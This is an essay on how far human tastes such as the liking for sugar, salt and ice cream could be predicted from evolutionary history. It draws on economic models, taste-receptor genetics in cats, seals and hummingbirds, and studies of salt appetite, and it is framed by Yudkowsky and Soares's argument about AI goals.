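# Whether human values can be inferred from knowledge of evolutionary history

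## The question, and what counts as a prediction

Natural selection spreads a heritable trait through a population when its bearers leave more surviving descendants than others do. It explains human eyes and livers, and most biologists think it also explains much of what people want, including food, sex and the company of friends. Explaining these wants is different from predicting them in advance. The question is how much of what people value an observer could predict if they knew how humans evolved, and in what surroundings, but had never seen how people live now.

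The question of whether human values can be inferred from evolutionary history interests economists, who usually take preferences as given and would like to know where they come from, and psychologists who explain the mind by its evolutionary past. But it is prominent now because of an argument about AI. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody should build a machine more intelligent than humans, partly because nobody could tell from its training what it would end up wanting. They use evolution as a precedent. Chapter 4, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, includes a dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth, and its best-known example is about dessert.

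Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* retells the example. Aliens who had studied human evolution closely could work out that people crave fat and sugar, because human bodies can digest them for energy. They might even predict a taste for salt, but they would not predict ice cream. They would expect people to like something fatty, sweet and salty, and the book's own suggestion, "raw bear fat" with honey and salt flakes, fits that description better than ice cream does. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* makes the point more abstractly. Ice cream looks like an arbitrary choice among the many possible calorie-rich foods, and aliens watching millions of years ago could hardly have guessed that people would prefer it to everything their ancestors could get.

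The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias the day the book came out. He reads the book as claiming that the selection that shaped a creature tells you little about what it will want in other conditions, and he doubts that one can predict nothing. The aliens in the book's example correctly predict that humans will want fat and sugar, and perhaps salt, so even this example shows that some prediction is possible. The remaining question is how precisely someone who knows a creature's evolutionary history can specify its wants, and at what point they have to guess.

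### Why selection leaves tastes behind

Inclusive fitness determines which traits spread under natural selection. It is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations, through its own offspring and through its effect on those of relatives. A childless woman who keeps three nieces alive through a famine, for example, adds to her inclusive fitness. Nobody has found a creature that wants inclusive fitness and nothing else, although one might expect natural selection to produce them. An observer could easily infer what such creatures value.

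Yudkowsky and Soares explain why with the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters with little food. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. In principle, a squirrel could do better by wanting descendants and planning for them. It would choose hiding places that it could remember and that other foragers would miss, whereas real squirrels, in the few studies that the supplement mentions, leave more than 70 percent of what they hide unrecovered. But such planning requires understanding winter, eating, mating and how they are related, and squirrels had to survive winters before any of them had a brain capable of that. Even a slight urge to hoard helped immediately, whereas planning would have required a lot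 of mental machinery before it helped at all.

The squirrel has a proxy, meaning something a creature wants for its own sake because wanting it used to raise fitness. Proxies can be crude. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced. On this account, human appetite also began as a proxy. To care about nutrition itself, an early mammal would have had to evolve genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which flavours go with healthy food, and for connecting that knowledge to its preferences. Connecting the sensation of sweetness to an existing reward system was far simpler, and it worked well enough in the ancestral environment, meaning the conditions in which selection acted on the trait.

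Humans spoil this neat story a little, because humans do understand winter and eating and mating, and have kept their appetites anyway. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, built a model of why a clever creature would still need them. Their agent faces one choice: accept an option, say eating something, or reject it. Accepting leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability *p*, and rejecting leads to success with probability *q*. The agent sees noisy signals of both and turns them into estimates by a single fixed rule. It gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and an amount *y* from the act of eating itself, so *y* is its taste for the food. Write Δ for the true difference *p* − *q* and δ for the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent eats whenever *y* + δ is above zero. The value of *y* that yields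 the most successes satisfies

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

The best taste makes the agent undecided exactly when a perfect reasoner with the same signals would be undecided. If the agent reads its signals correctly, the best *y* is zero, and an agent that cares only about success does better than one that also enjoys its food. If it misreads them, some liking or dislike of the act itself nearly always does better than none.

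Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for selection to improve an animal's beliefs than to adjust its tastes. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can settle on the right amount of liking, however complicated the chemistry by which carrots help. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require trial and error over vastly more possibilities. They remark that a fairly complete basic grammar would fit in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands. Nor can an animal learn such things for itself, because one lifetime is too short to find out by experiment which nutrients go with healthy births. They also cite earlier work by Arthur Robson, who argued that a creature whose only reward was descendants would have far too few data points to learn from.

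In an invented example, a foraging animal finds five fruit trees. Each fruit adds 4 units to its fitness, where a unit is, say, a hundredth of a surviving offspring. Climbing the trees reduces its fitness by 0.5, 2, 3, 5 and 8 units, and the animal estimates these losses correctly. But the benefit of the fruit arrives months later as winter fat, and the animal estimates it at only 1 unit. It climbs a tree whenever the benefit it expects, plus any pleasure it takes in the fruit, exceeds the loss from climbing.

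| What the animal believes the fruit is worth | Its taste for fruit | Trees it climbs | Fitness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 (too low) | 3 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 1 (too low) | 8 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4 (correct) | 0 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |

A taste of 3 lets the ignorant animal do as well as the well-informed one, but would harm an animal that was already well informed. Suppose the ignorant animal, with its taste of 3, moves to an orchard where it loses 0.5 units on every climb and is already so fat that eating another fruit does it 2 units of damage. It still acts as though the fruit were worth 4, so it keeps picking fruit and loses 2.5 units each time. Biologists call this a mismatch, a gap between the environment that shaped a trait and the one in which the trait now operates. Soares gave a human example on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that enjoying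 sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they could invent Oreos and Doritos. An Oreo is arguably also a superstimulus, an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one did.

The table also shows that an observer can't infer the strength of a taste from the value of its object alone. The fruit is worth 4 in every row, yet the best taste for it is 3 in one animal and 0 in the other. Samuelson and Swinkels argue more generally that the utility of an act should make up for whatever part of its evolutionary value the agent fails to grasp. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate fondness for courtship, however important courtship is. The errors that matter are those in close decisions, rather than the average error, because a taste changes behaviour only where the agent is nearly undecided. In one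 of their examples, the agent overrates an option on average but still gains fitness from liking it more, because it underrates the option in the close cases. So an observer who knows that fat was valuable to human ancestors can expect some liking for fat. To say how strong a liking, the observer would also have to know what those ancestors misunderstood about fat, and when.

The model applies a single rule to all signals, which Samuelson and Swinkels admit is obviously unrealistic. They defend the rule as a stand-in for the milder claim that no animal can tailor how it processes information to every situation it meets, which seems hard to dispute. A more serious limitation for prediction is that they choose in advance what the taste is for. They write "eating a steak", and the model then gives the best utility for it. A real animal responds to a smell or a texture, or perhaps to the sight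 of others eating, and the equation doesn't help us work out which.

### Taste, ranking and outcome

"What people want" covers at least three things that an observer might try to predict, and ice cream is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

The first is a **taste**, a kind of sensation or situation that an agent finds rewarding, whether in food or anything else. The observer reasons that energy was scarce and that fat and sugar supply it, and correctly predicts that people will enjoy both.

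A **ranking** is the order in which an agent prefers the particular things on offer. Thousands of possible foods contain fat and sugar, and the observer has to say which of them people will like best. The reasoning about scarce energy gives the observer no grounds to predict that the food will be cold, contain whipped cream or taste of vanilla. If anything, the observer would predict that people most like the foods with the most fat and sugar per mouthful, and ice cream is far from the top of that list.

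The **outcome** is what the agent does or produces, given its tastes, knowledge, technology, costs and culture. To predict it here, the observer must foresee that people would keep cattle, grow sugar on plantations, build freezers and fill shops with tubs of ice cream. Someone could rank people's tastes correctly and still miss this, because if people's favourite food were very expensive to make, shops would be full of their third favourite. A shrewd guess about farming might also lead the observer to dairy desserts without any insight into what people like best. Signore Galilei relies on this difference when he concedes that aliens might foresee what people would enjoy if they came across it, but denies that the aliens could infer from this what people usually eat.

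Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction in a passage on AI, where they list the preferences that develop inside a system separately from the way it later fulfils them. Their evolutionary examples tend to blur the two. They write that the link between a creature's training and "what it winds up doing" can get twisted, but what a creature does is part of the outcome, not one of its preferences. The ice cream example doesn't show that human tastes themselves were unforeseeable.

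Rankings are also hard to predict, because people's likings depend partly on what they have learned is safe and on what is in front of them. In Germany raw pork is an ordinary sandwich filling, while in many other places people find the idea disgusting. Samuelson and Swinkels give a reason why selection might favour likings that shift with what is in view. Suppose the ancestors of humans could judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well, because game and weather change quickly and a hunter can keep track of them, but judged the risk of famine badly, because several good years are a poor guide to the next one. A fixed liking for meat would then either send them on hunts they rightly thought too dangerous or let them turn down meat they should have eaten. They would do better with a moderate liking for meat and a pang at leaving it uneaten when it was in front of them. The pang would push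 them to eat that meat without much affecting their judgement about hunting. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. If they are right, the question "which food do people like most?" has no single answer.

How narrow a prediction is matters as much as whether it comes true. "Something sweet and fatty" covers baklava and peanut butter as well as ice cream, so it was unlikely to fail. Predictions can also miss by a little or a lot. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, grants that a taste for sugary berries would lead you to expect a species that eats berries, not ice cream, but calls the gap modest. A species that devoted its life to eating as much sugar as it could without dying would be a real surprise.

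### What the observer is told

Much of the disagreement over ice cream is about what the aliens are assumed to know. A commenter on the LessWrong post *i ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* listed what they would need to know to predict chocolate ice cream. The list includes the chemistry of the biosphere, the niches of different animals, how mammals raise their young, how parasites work, and enough about the nervous systems of insects and humans to guess that something like caffeine might exist and that people would enjoy it. Without that knowledge, the commenter thought, the aliens could only suggest things like gasoline, which is a reasonable answer to a question that mentions only energy.

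The observer's score therefore depends on what the file contains. Given only selection pressures (energy was scarce, bodies lost salt, spoiled meat killed people), the observer can list needs but can hardly name a food. Information about human anatomy and digestion lets the observer narrow those needs to particular molecules, and ecology identifies the plants and animals that contained them. Technology, especially the domestication of plants and animals, bears mostly on the outcome, because it determines what people can make cheaply and in bulk.

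There is no principled limit on how much the observer may be told. Another commenter in the same discussion, who thought the prediction quite feasible, complained that to "predict" ice cream he had to pretend not to know things he did know, and that no one could tell him which or why. He argued that aliens who had watched humans long enough to see them deal with bears would also have noticed what they did with wolves. The complaint is a good one, but as the observer is told more, inference from evolutionary origins eventually turns into observation. A sweet receptor on the tongue is already a record of what selection favoured. An observer with a complete wiring diagram of the human brain might be able to read off what people want without any evolutionary reasoning, and one with a supermarket's sales figures would not need to reason at all. The most we can ask is that people who claim the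 observer succeeds or fails state what they let the observer know, since a failure may only reflect a lack of information.

### Predictions and stories

Another difficulty is that everyone who has played the observer already knew about ice cream. The commenter who found the prediction feasible gave sensible reasons, but other readers answered that such reasons are easy to find once you know what you have to explain. One asked whether he could also predict a feature of the evolved world that he didn't already know about. He replied that this was not quite the right question and that he had never worked by forecasting from first principles. His reply was candid, but it did not resolve the doubt about hindsight.

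A novel prediction is a claim that someone derives from a theory before the fact is known, unlike an explanation fitted afterwards. Thought experiments about aliens can involve either. In *The Alien's Challenge*, Stewart-Williams (2018) opens a book on human evolution with an alien scientist whose task is the opposite of the observer's. This alien has already seen people, and wants to know why they fall in love, help strangers and enjoy "splodges of colour on canvas". An evolutionary theory might explain all of this convincingly and still have been no help in predicting any of it.

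The classic warning about such answers is a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. It criticises many biologists for dividing an organism into traits and thinking up an advantage for each one. If the first story failed they told another, and they asked little more of a story than that it be consistent with natural selection, so no trait could ever count against the method. Gould and Lewontin's main alternative was the by-product, a trait that selection did not favour in itself but that came along with one that it did. They compared by-products to the tapering triangular spaces that unavoidably appear between rounded arches when a builder sets a dome on them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so beautifully that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Some human wants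 could be by-products, and the observer will never discover those by asking what a trait was *for*.

Evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental traits by the problems that human ancestors faced, answered that their hypotheses had led them to facts that nobody had thought to look for. David Buss and colleagues (1998) listed many such findings in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, and added that calling something a by-product requires evidence, like any other claim. Writers in the field often cite the work of Irwin Silverman and Marion Eals (1992). Psychologists already knew that men on average do better on some spatial tests, such as rotating shapes in the mind. Silverman and Eals reasoned that if women had done most of the gathering in the ancestral environment, they should be better than men at remembering where things are, and their tests found that women were. Daniel Voyer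 and colleagues (2007) later pooled many studies and also found an advantage for women, though a modest one.

This counters the charge that evolutionary hypotheses can only explain what people already know. It is less clear how much this helps the observer. Silverman and Eals predicted a direction, and since only two were possible, a guess had a decent chance of being right. They also predicted an ability, but the observer needs to predict what people want.

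The same standard applies to those who say that the observer must fail. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They are criticizing the forecast about AI, but the same complaint can be made about the ice cream example, which is a single case that Yudkowsky and Soares picked knowing the answer. Someone who wanted to show the observer succeeding could have picked the fear of heights.

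## Sweet and salty tastes

The aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's example predict that people like sugar, and perhaps that they like salt. Both predictions rely on the argument that human ancestors needed the substance and had trouble getting enough of it, so their descendants should enjoy its taste. This argument works much better for sugar than for salt.

Monkeys and apes have eaten fruit for tens of millions of years, and the sugar in ripe fruit is a concentrated source of energy. An animal that could taste whether a fig was ripe, and preferred ripe ones, got more energy for the same climb. Milk also contains a sugar, lactose, and a newborn mammal has to want milk immediately. An observer who knew this much could predict that people enjoy sugar, that they enjoy it from birth, and that animals whose ancestors stopped eating sugar will have lost the taste for it. Anyone making these predictions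 already knows that people like sugar, so the first is no test, but the other two are better tests because researchers did not know the answers beforehand.

### Newborn babies

In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of different liquids on newborn babies' tongues and photographed their faces. Some of the babies had never been fed. Sugar relaxed their faces and often produced something like a smile, followed by sucking and licking. A bitter liquid made them gape. Babies born without most of the upper part of the brain made the same faces, so the reaction doesn't depend on the parts of the brain that people use to think about food.

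Desor, Maller and Turner (1973), in *Taste in Acceptance of Sugars by Human Infants*, offered babies between one and four days old plain water and solutions of four sugars at several strengths, and recorded how much they drank. The babies drank more sugar solution than water, and more of the strong solutions than of the weak ones. They also drank more sucrose (table sugar) and fructose than glucose or lactose, which taste less sweet to adults. Lactose is the sugar in breast milk, and it provides about as much energy as sucrose at the same molar concentration. So within days of birth, babies preferred sucrose, which breast milk doesn't contain, to lactose, apparently because sucrose is sweeter.

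Facial expressions are a rougher measure than drinking. According to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (2025), a review of research on how babies feed, infants up to six months old make only 3 to 5 percent more expressions associated with liking when they taste sugar solution than when they taste water. The review also notes that doctors and nurses give babies a 24 percent sucrose solution during injections because the taste activates the body's own opioids and reduces the pain.

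These experiments support the prediction that people like sweetness from birth, but they can't show why. Milk would explain it as well as fruit does. Testing whether diet accounts for the taste requires studying animals with other diets.

### Animals that lost the taste

Mammals detect sugar mainly with a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. T1R3 also pairs with a third protein, T1R1, to detect amino acids, the building blocks of protein. This second pair produces umami, the savoury taste of meat and broth. An animal with a broken T1R2 gene can therefore still taste meat, but it can't taste sugar.

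Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, investigated why cats ignore sweet food although dogs love it. Cats like some amino acids and avoid bitter and very sour things, so the fault had to lie in their detection of sweetness alone. The researchers found that the cat's T1R3 gene is intact and that its taste buds make the protein. The T1R2 gene, however, lacks 247 letters of DNA. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so they misread everything after the gap and soon reach a signal to stop. The researchers found no trace of T1R2 in the taste buds. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion. Consistent with this, *Cats and Carbohydrates*, a review of feline nutrition, reports that cats cannot tell sugar water from plain water, and that lions show no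 preference for any of the sugars or artificial sweeteners that researchers have offered them.

It isn't clear whether the meat diet or the broken gene came first. Li and colleagues write that the loss of the receptor was very likely an important event in the evolution of the cat's carnivorous behaviour, which leaves open the possibility that the ancestors of cats took to meat partly because nothing tasted sweet to them. The observer's argument depends on the opposite order, in which the ancestors of cats already lived on meat, so a kitten born with a broken sweet receptor was no worse off than its siblings, and the broken gene spread by chance. The cat's gene contains several further stop signals, which suggests that selection no longer removes damage to it. But such damage would have built up after the receptor was lost, whatever caused the loss.

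The loss of sweet taste in a single family could be an accident. The same laboratory made a new prediction, that other strict meat-eaters might have lost the taste too, and the results supported it. Jiang, Josue and colleagues (2012), in *Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals*, examined the T1R2 gene in 12 other species from the Carnivora, the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs, bears and seals. Seven of them had a broken copy: the sea lion, the fur seal, the Pacific harbour seal, the Asian otter, the spotted hyena, the banded linsang and the fossa, a cat-like hunter from Madagascar. All seven eat only meat or fish. The damage was in different places in the gene, so the taste had been lost several times independently. In Neuroscience News' *Extensive Taste Loss in Mammals*, the senior author, Gary Beauchamp, calls it "quite unexpected" that this had happened in so many species.

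*A Matter of Taste* (2017), a review of lost taste genes in vertebrates, notes that the Canadian otter and the ferret are exceptions, since they live on meat but still have an intact T1R2 gene. Other biologists found larger mismatches outside the Carnivora and concluded that diet was a poor guide to taste receptors. For instance, chickens and zebra finches eat grain and seeds but have no T1R2 gene.

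Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, tried to settle the debate for the Carnivora. They grouped species by what they eat over a year and predicted whether species with each diet should keep the sweet receptor. Animals that eat plants should keep it, and so should animals that eat insects, because insects contain sugar. Animals that eat other vertebrates, fish or shellfish should lose it, as should animals that swallow their food whole and may never taste it. They then compared the predictions with genes and, where they could, with behaviour.

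| What the diet predicts | Species without the sweet receptor | Species with it |
|---|---|---|
| The receptor disappears | 27 | 5 |
| The receptor survives | 0 | 11 |

For 38 of the 43 species, diet correctly predicts whether the receptor was lost. Guessing "lost" every time would have been right for 27. The evidence is weaker than 43 independent cases would provide, because related species inherit the same broken gene, and the 27 species without the receptor trace back to 11 separate losses. Biologists had also published many of those losses before Wolsan and Sato drew up their categories, so hindsight may have made the predictions slightly more accurate.

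They explain the five exceptions by arguing that losing a receptor takes time. After a change of diet, a broken receptor gene no longer harms the animal, but the right mutation still has to occur and spread by chance, which can take millions of years. The proteins may also have other functions in the body that slow the loss. This explanation is plausible, but it protects the theory from one kind of counterexample, because any meat-eater that can still taste sugar may simply not have lost the receptor yet. Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of defence. An animal that eats sugary food but has lost the receptor could still refute the theory, and Wolsan and Sato found none in the Carnivora.

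Wolsan and Sato had predicted that animals that eat land vertebrates would keep the umami receptor, because muscle is full of the compounds it detects. But *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids* (2025) reports that a group of meat-eating relatives of the weasel has lost it.

Insect-eating bats have sweet receptor genes that look undamaged, yet they are indifferent to sucrose, fructose and glucose. Some researchers concluded that these bats had lost their sweet taste. Wolsan and Sato doubt this because the bats' receptor does respond to one artificial sweetener, and because nobody had tested trehalose, the main sugar in insect blood. If they are right, an animal that is indifferent to common sugars may still like one that experimenters haven't tested.

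The seed-eating birds are easier to explain if the observer knows the order of events. Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs, and *The avian taste system* (2023), a review, suggests that they lost T1R2 in that period, as cats did later. Some of their descendants then took up fruit and grain, but the change of diet didn't restore the gene. An observer who knew only what chickens eat would wrongly expect them to taste sweetness. The observer therefore has to know what an animal's ancestors ate, and in what order, because a taste lost when selection no longer maintained it may not return when it would be useful again.

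Animals that have lost the sweet receptor sometimes regain a taste for sugar through a different receptor. Hummingbirds, like other birds, lack T1R2, but they live on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. In their closest relatives, the insect-eating swifts, the umami receptor detects amino acids. In hummingbirds, changes to both of the receptor's proteins have made it respond to sugars. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* (2022) reconstructs the receptors of extinct birds and dates the change to at least 22 million years ago, after the ancestors of hummingbirds had separated from those of swifts. Someone who knew that hummingbirds had lived on nectar for that long would have predicted that they like sugar, while someone reasoning from their genes, who knew only that birds have no sweet receptor, would have predicted indifference.

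### Sweetness without energy

Humans and hummingbirds have different receptors for the same sugars, so comparing them is a good way to find out whether each values sweetness or energy. Nectar and fruit contain both, so an animal in the wild that wants either will get both. Artificial sweeteners separate the two because they can taste sweet while providing little or no energy.

Chemists make sucralose by replacing three groups of atoms in a molecule of table sugar with chlorine. It activates the human sweet receptor so strongly that it tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar, but the body gets almost no energy from it. People who know this still enjoy it, and many buy it because it provides so little energy. This suggests that people want the sensation of sweetness rather than the energy, and that energy was only the reason selection favoured ancestors who wanted that sensation. The newborns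 who preferred sucrose to lactose are a smaller example of the same thing.

Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds drink a solution of erythritol, a sweetener with almost no calories, as eagerly as sugar water. They decide within about a quarter of a second, after three or four licks, so they can't be responding to any effect of the food on their bodies. But they strongly prefer sugar to aspartame, which tastes very sweet to people but does not activate the birds' sugar receptor. Wild Anna's hummingbirds dislike aspartame, cyclamate and acesulfame K, all used in diet drinks, and at high concentrations they shake their heads or spit the mixture out. They also reject sucralose, even though it activates their sugar receptor in the laboratory, presumably because it also triggers another taste.

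Both species ate sugar for its energy, so an observer who knew only their diets could predict that both like it. But the observer could not tell from those diets that one species would enjoy aspartame and the other would spit it out. Neither species' ancestors ever encountered aspartame, so selection could not favour one reaction to it over the other. The difference depends on the shapes of the receptors, which depend on which old protein happened to be available when each lineage needed a sugar detector. An observer who had the receptors could test aspartame on them in a dish and would probably get the answer right, though sucralose shows that even this test can mislead.

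Animals can value sugar for more than its sweetness. *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (de Araujo et al., 2008) describes mice that lacked a protein needed for tasting sweetness. At first these mice treated sugar water like plain water. After some days of drinking each in a different place, they came to prefer the place where they had drunk sugar water. Sucralose had no such effect. So mice have at least two reasons to want sugar: a taste that works immediately, and a slower signal from the body that artificial sweeteners don't trigger. If people are similar, they may enjoy a diet cola and still find it less satisfying than one with sugar. The sweetener example would then show that sweetness is one of the things people value for its own sake, but not that the energy they swallow has no value to them.

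### Sodium hunger in rats and people

The prediction about salt looks even more secure at first. Animals need the sodium in table salt for nerve signals and muscle contractions. They constantly lose it in urine and, in some species, sweat, and they cannot make more. Most plants contain very little. Beauchamp (2009) notes in *Salt Taste* that livestock keepers long struggled to find enough salt for themselves and their animals. Wild plant-eaters have the same problem. Moose, caribou and wild relatives of sheep visit salt deposits, and elephants search for them. *Sex Differences in Salt Appetite* describes animals taking large risks to reach these deposits.

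Human ancestors ate a lot of plants, lived in hot places and sweated heavily. An observer who knew this would probably predict an appetite for sodium that works like thirst, growing when the body runs short and fading when it has enough.

Rats have this appetite. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes two standard ways to produce it. One is to feed rats a sodium-free diet for at least a week. The other takes only a day or two because it adds furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium. The rats then drink salt solutions so strong that they would normally avoid them. They don't need to learn this. Leshem (2020), in *Salt need needs investigation*, reports that rat pups short of salt will lick it by the twelfth day of life, and that at weaning they can tell sodium from other minerals. A shortage can also increase a rat's liking for salt for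 the rest of its life.

Leshem finds hardly any evidence of a sodium appetite in humans, and he knows of no reliable study in which people who lacked sodium spontaneously wanted salt. Endurance athletes sometimes lose so much sodium in sweat, or dilute it so much by drinking water, that their lives are in danger, yet they don't seek out salt. Doctors have to diagnose and treat the shortage, and people have died of it with salt available. In his earlier *Biobehavior of the human love of salt* (2009), Leshem concluded that human salt intake doesn't fit the model of a regulated appetite, although people may still tend to learn the benefits of salt when they badly need it.

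People and animals also want salt in different forms. Many animals lick rock salt and drink salty water, preferring a solution of about 0.9 percent, but they don't much like salt in their food. Very few people eat pure salt or drink salty water for pleasure, yet they relish tomato soup with the same concentration of salt. Animals that are short of sodium will take it in any mineral form, whereas people want table salt.

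The best-known case on the other side is a small boy whom Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described in 1940. Adrenal disease kept his body from retaining sodium, and he ate large amounts of plain salt. He died soon after a hospital put him on an ordinary diet. He seems to have craved the salt he needed. Leshem doesn't think this case or the few experiments on volunteers establish an inborn appetite. His explanation is that children with similar diseases learn to want salt because it quickly makes them feel better. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Leshem does cite two studies by his own group in which people liked salt more after exercise.

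Researchers still disagree about how far the findings in rats apply to humans. *Gut Microbiota as a Mediator of Dietary Salt Effects on Blood Pressure* (2026) states without qualification that when sodium levels fall, cells in the brain generate a specific craving for salt. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* (2026) says that the evidence for such a mechanism is more limited in humans than in animals. People have the brain circuits and hormones, but lack the behaviour that the observer was trying to predict.

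### Why scarcity didn't settle it

People don't hunger for sodium as rats do, perhaps because it wasn't scarce enough for our ancestors. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* notes that the supply on land varied greatly by place and by how people got their food. Meat contains sodium, so ancestors who hunted successfully may have had little trouble getting enough.

Selection may also have dealt with the shortage by making the body lose less sodium, rather than by making people seek more. The Yanomami, who live in the Amazon rainforest, add no salt to their food and eat less than 1 gram of sodium a day, which corresponds to about 2.5 grams of salt. They stay healthy because their hormones make the kidneys retain nearly all of it, and very little appears in their urine. Some researchers take the body's elaborate system for retaining sodium as evidence that human ancestors were chronically short of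 it. They may well be right, but the better this system works, the less a person needs a craving for salt.

The observer cannot infer that people will want something just because their ancestors needed it and it was scarce, since selection may have solved the shortage in another way, such as by making the kidneys excrete less of it. The sugar example hides this problem because an animal cannot meet its energy needs for long by excreting less sugar, so it has to eat. Kidneys can conserve sodium, however, so an observer who knew only about the shortage could not tell whether selection had produced kidneys that conserve more sodium, a strong appetite for it, or some of each.

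People may like salt for its effects on food rather than for its sodium. Salt suppresses bitterness, brings out other flavours and preserves food. If so, their liking is partly a by-product of how different tastes interact. Leshem is reluctant to accept this as the full explanation. He points out that sodium is the only nutrient with its own dedicated receptor on the tongue, and he asks why taste would respond to salt in this way if doing so brought no benefit. He also admits that there is little evidence that differences between people in their appetite for salt are inherited. This is weaker evidence against an evolved appetite than it might seem, because a trait that everyone shares, such as having two eyes, can evolve without leaving inherited differences.

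### Learning to like salt

Babies like sweet tastes from birth. According to *Reducing Sodium in Foods*, a review of the effects of salt on flavour, they start to prefer salt solutions to water only after about six months. Many researchers think babies learn this preference from experience with salty food. The timing alone can't prove this, because their sense of taste may simply have matured by then.

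Leshem thinks the usual explanation, that people learn to like salt by eating salty food early in life, is mostly wrong. If it were right, children and teenagers should want about as much salt as their parents have given them, but they want more than they have ever had, especially during growth spurts. Rats raised on salty food have generally not grown up to prefer salt. An early shortage of salt does seem to matter. In a group of 41 children aged about ten, those with the lowest sodium in their blood as newborns ate the most sodium. Teenagers whose mothers had suffered from severe morning sickness, which drains the body of sodium, also liked salt more. Leslie Stein and colleagues (1996) found an increased liking for salty food in adolescents who as babies had drunk a faulty formula that lacked chloride, the other element in table salt.

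These studies are small and mostly correlational. If they hold up, part of the rat's system has survived in humans. A shortage at the start of life, when the kidneys are immature, raises the liking for salt for years afterwards, while a shortage in adulthood, according to Leshem, no longer does. This pattern is easy to explain in evolutionary terms, since early hardship can be a sign of hardship to come, but probably no one would have predicted it.

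Adults who eat less salt can, surprisingly, come to like less of it. Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and Karl Engelman (1982), in *Long-Term Reduction in Dietary Sodium Alters the Taste of Salt*, had a group of young adults keep to a low-sodium diet for five months. Before and during the diet, the volunteers rated soups and crackers with different amounts of salt. The amount they liked best fell, but not in a comparison group who ate as usual. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* also reports that people on a low-sodium diet found food saltier and liked high concentrations of salt less, although it calls the evidence as a whole inconclusive. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* reports that the response to saltiness changes lastingly 4 to 12 weeks after the start of a low-sodium diet, and some bakers have used the effect to take salt out of bread gradually without losing customers.

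A sodium hunger like the rat's would have made these volunteers want saltier soup rather than less salty soup, because they were getting less sodium than before. They may never have been deficient enough to trigger such a hunger, since an ordinary diet contains far more sodium than anyone needs. Even so, something other than need was changing how much salt they liked. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* cites researchers who believe the cause was tasting less salt, not taking in less sodium. On that view, people come to like roughly the saltiness they are used to.

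The effect of events around birth on a person's liking for salt is easy to confuse with a claim that Leshem rejects, that eating salty food in infancy fixes this liking for life. The low-sodium diets show that an adult's liking also follows their present diet. A person's liking for salt is therefore hard to predict from their ancestors' needs, because it depends both on what happened around birth and on what the person has eaten in the last few months.

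### Direction, strength and flexibility

Both predictions were in the right direction, since people enjoy sugar and salted food. The observer could also have predicted when the liking for sugar begins and which other animals lack it. The prediction about salt holds only under certain conditions. People like salt in soup but dislike it in water, and an observer who reasoned from the need for sodium would have had no reason to expect the difference.

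Neither argument lets us predict how strong the taste for salt will be. Leshem estimates that humanity eats 80,000 tonnes of salt a day, or about 10.5 grams for each of 7.6 billion people. That is roughly eight times the 1.3 grams he says would be enough. The World Health Organization advises adults to stay below 5 grams, and *Sodium Intake and Disease* (2023) puts adults' average sodium intake at nearly double the recommended amount. An observer who knew how much sodium the body needs would be unlikely to guess that people eat this much.

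Sodium intake doesn't directly measure taste, because most sodium in modern diets comes from processed food, and people may eat it without having chosen it. Leshem replies that intake is just as high, or higher, where people eat less industrial food, which suggests that people like salt well beyond what they need. The Yanomami, who have no salt to add, show that humans can live on a fraction of this amount, but their low intake doesn't show whether they would enjoy salty food.

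Evolutionary history partly explains the excess, for sugar as well as salt. In the ancestral environment, nobody could get eight times the salt they needed day after day, so selection had little opportunity to limit how much salt people like. Leshem adds that the damage from too much salt, such as high blood pressure and strokes, mostly comes after people have had their children, so it has little effect on how many descendants they leave. An observer could have predicted from this that people with unlimited salt and sugar would eat too much of both, but not how much they would eat.

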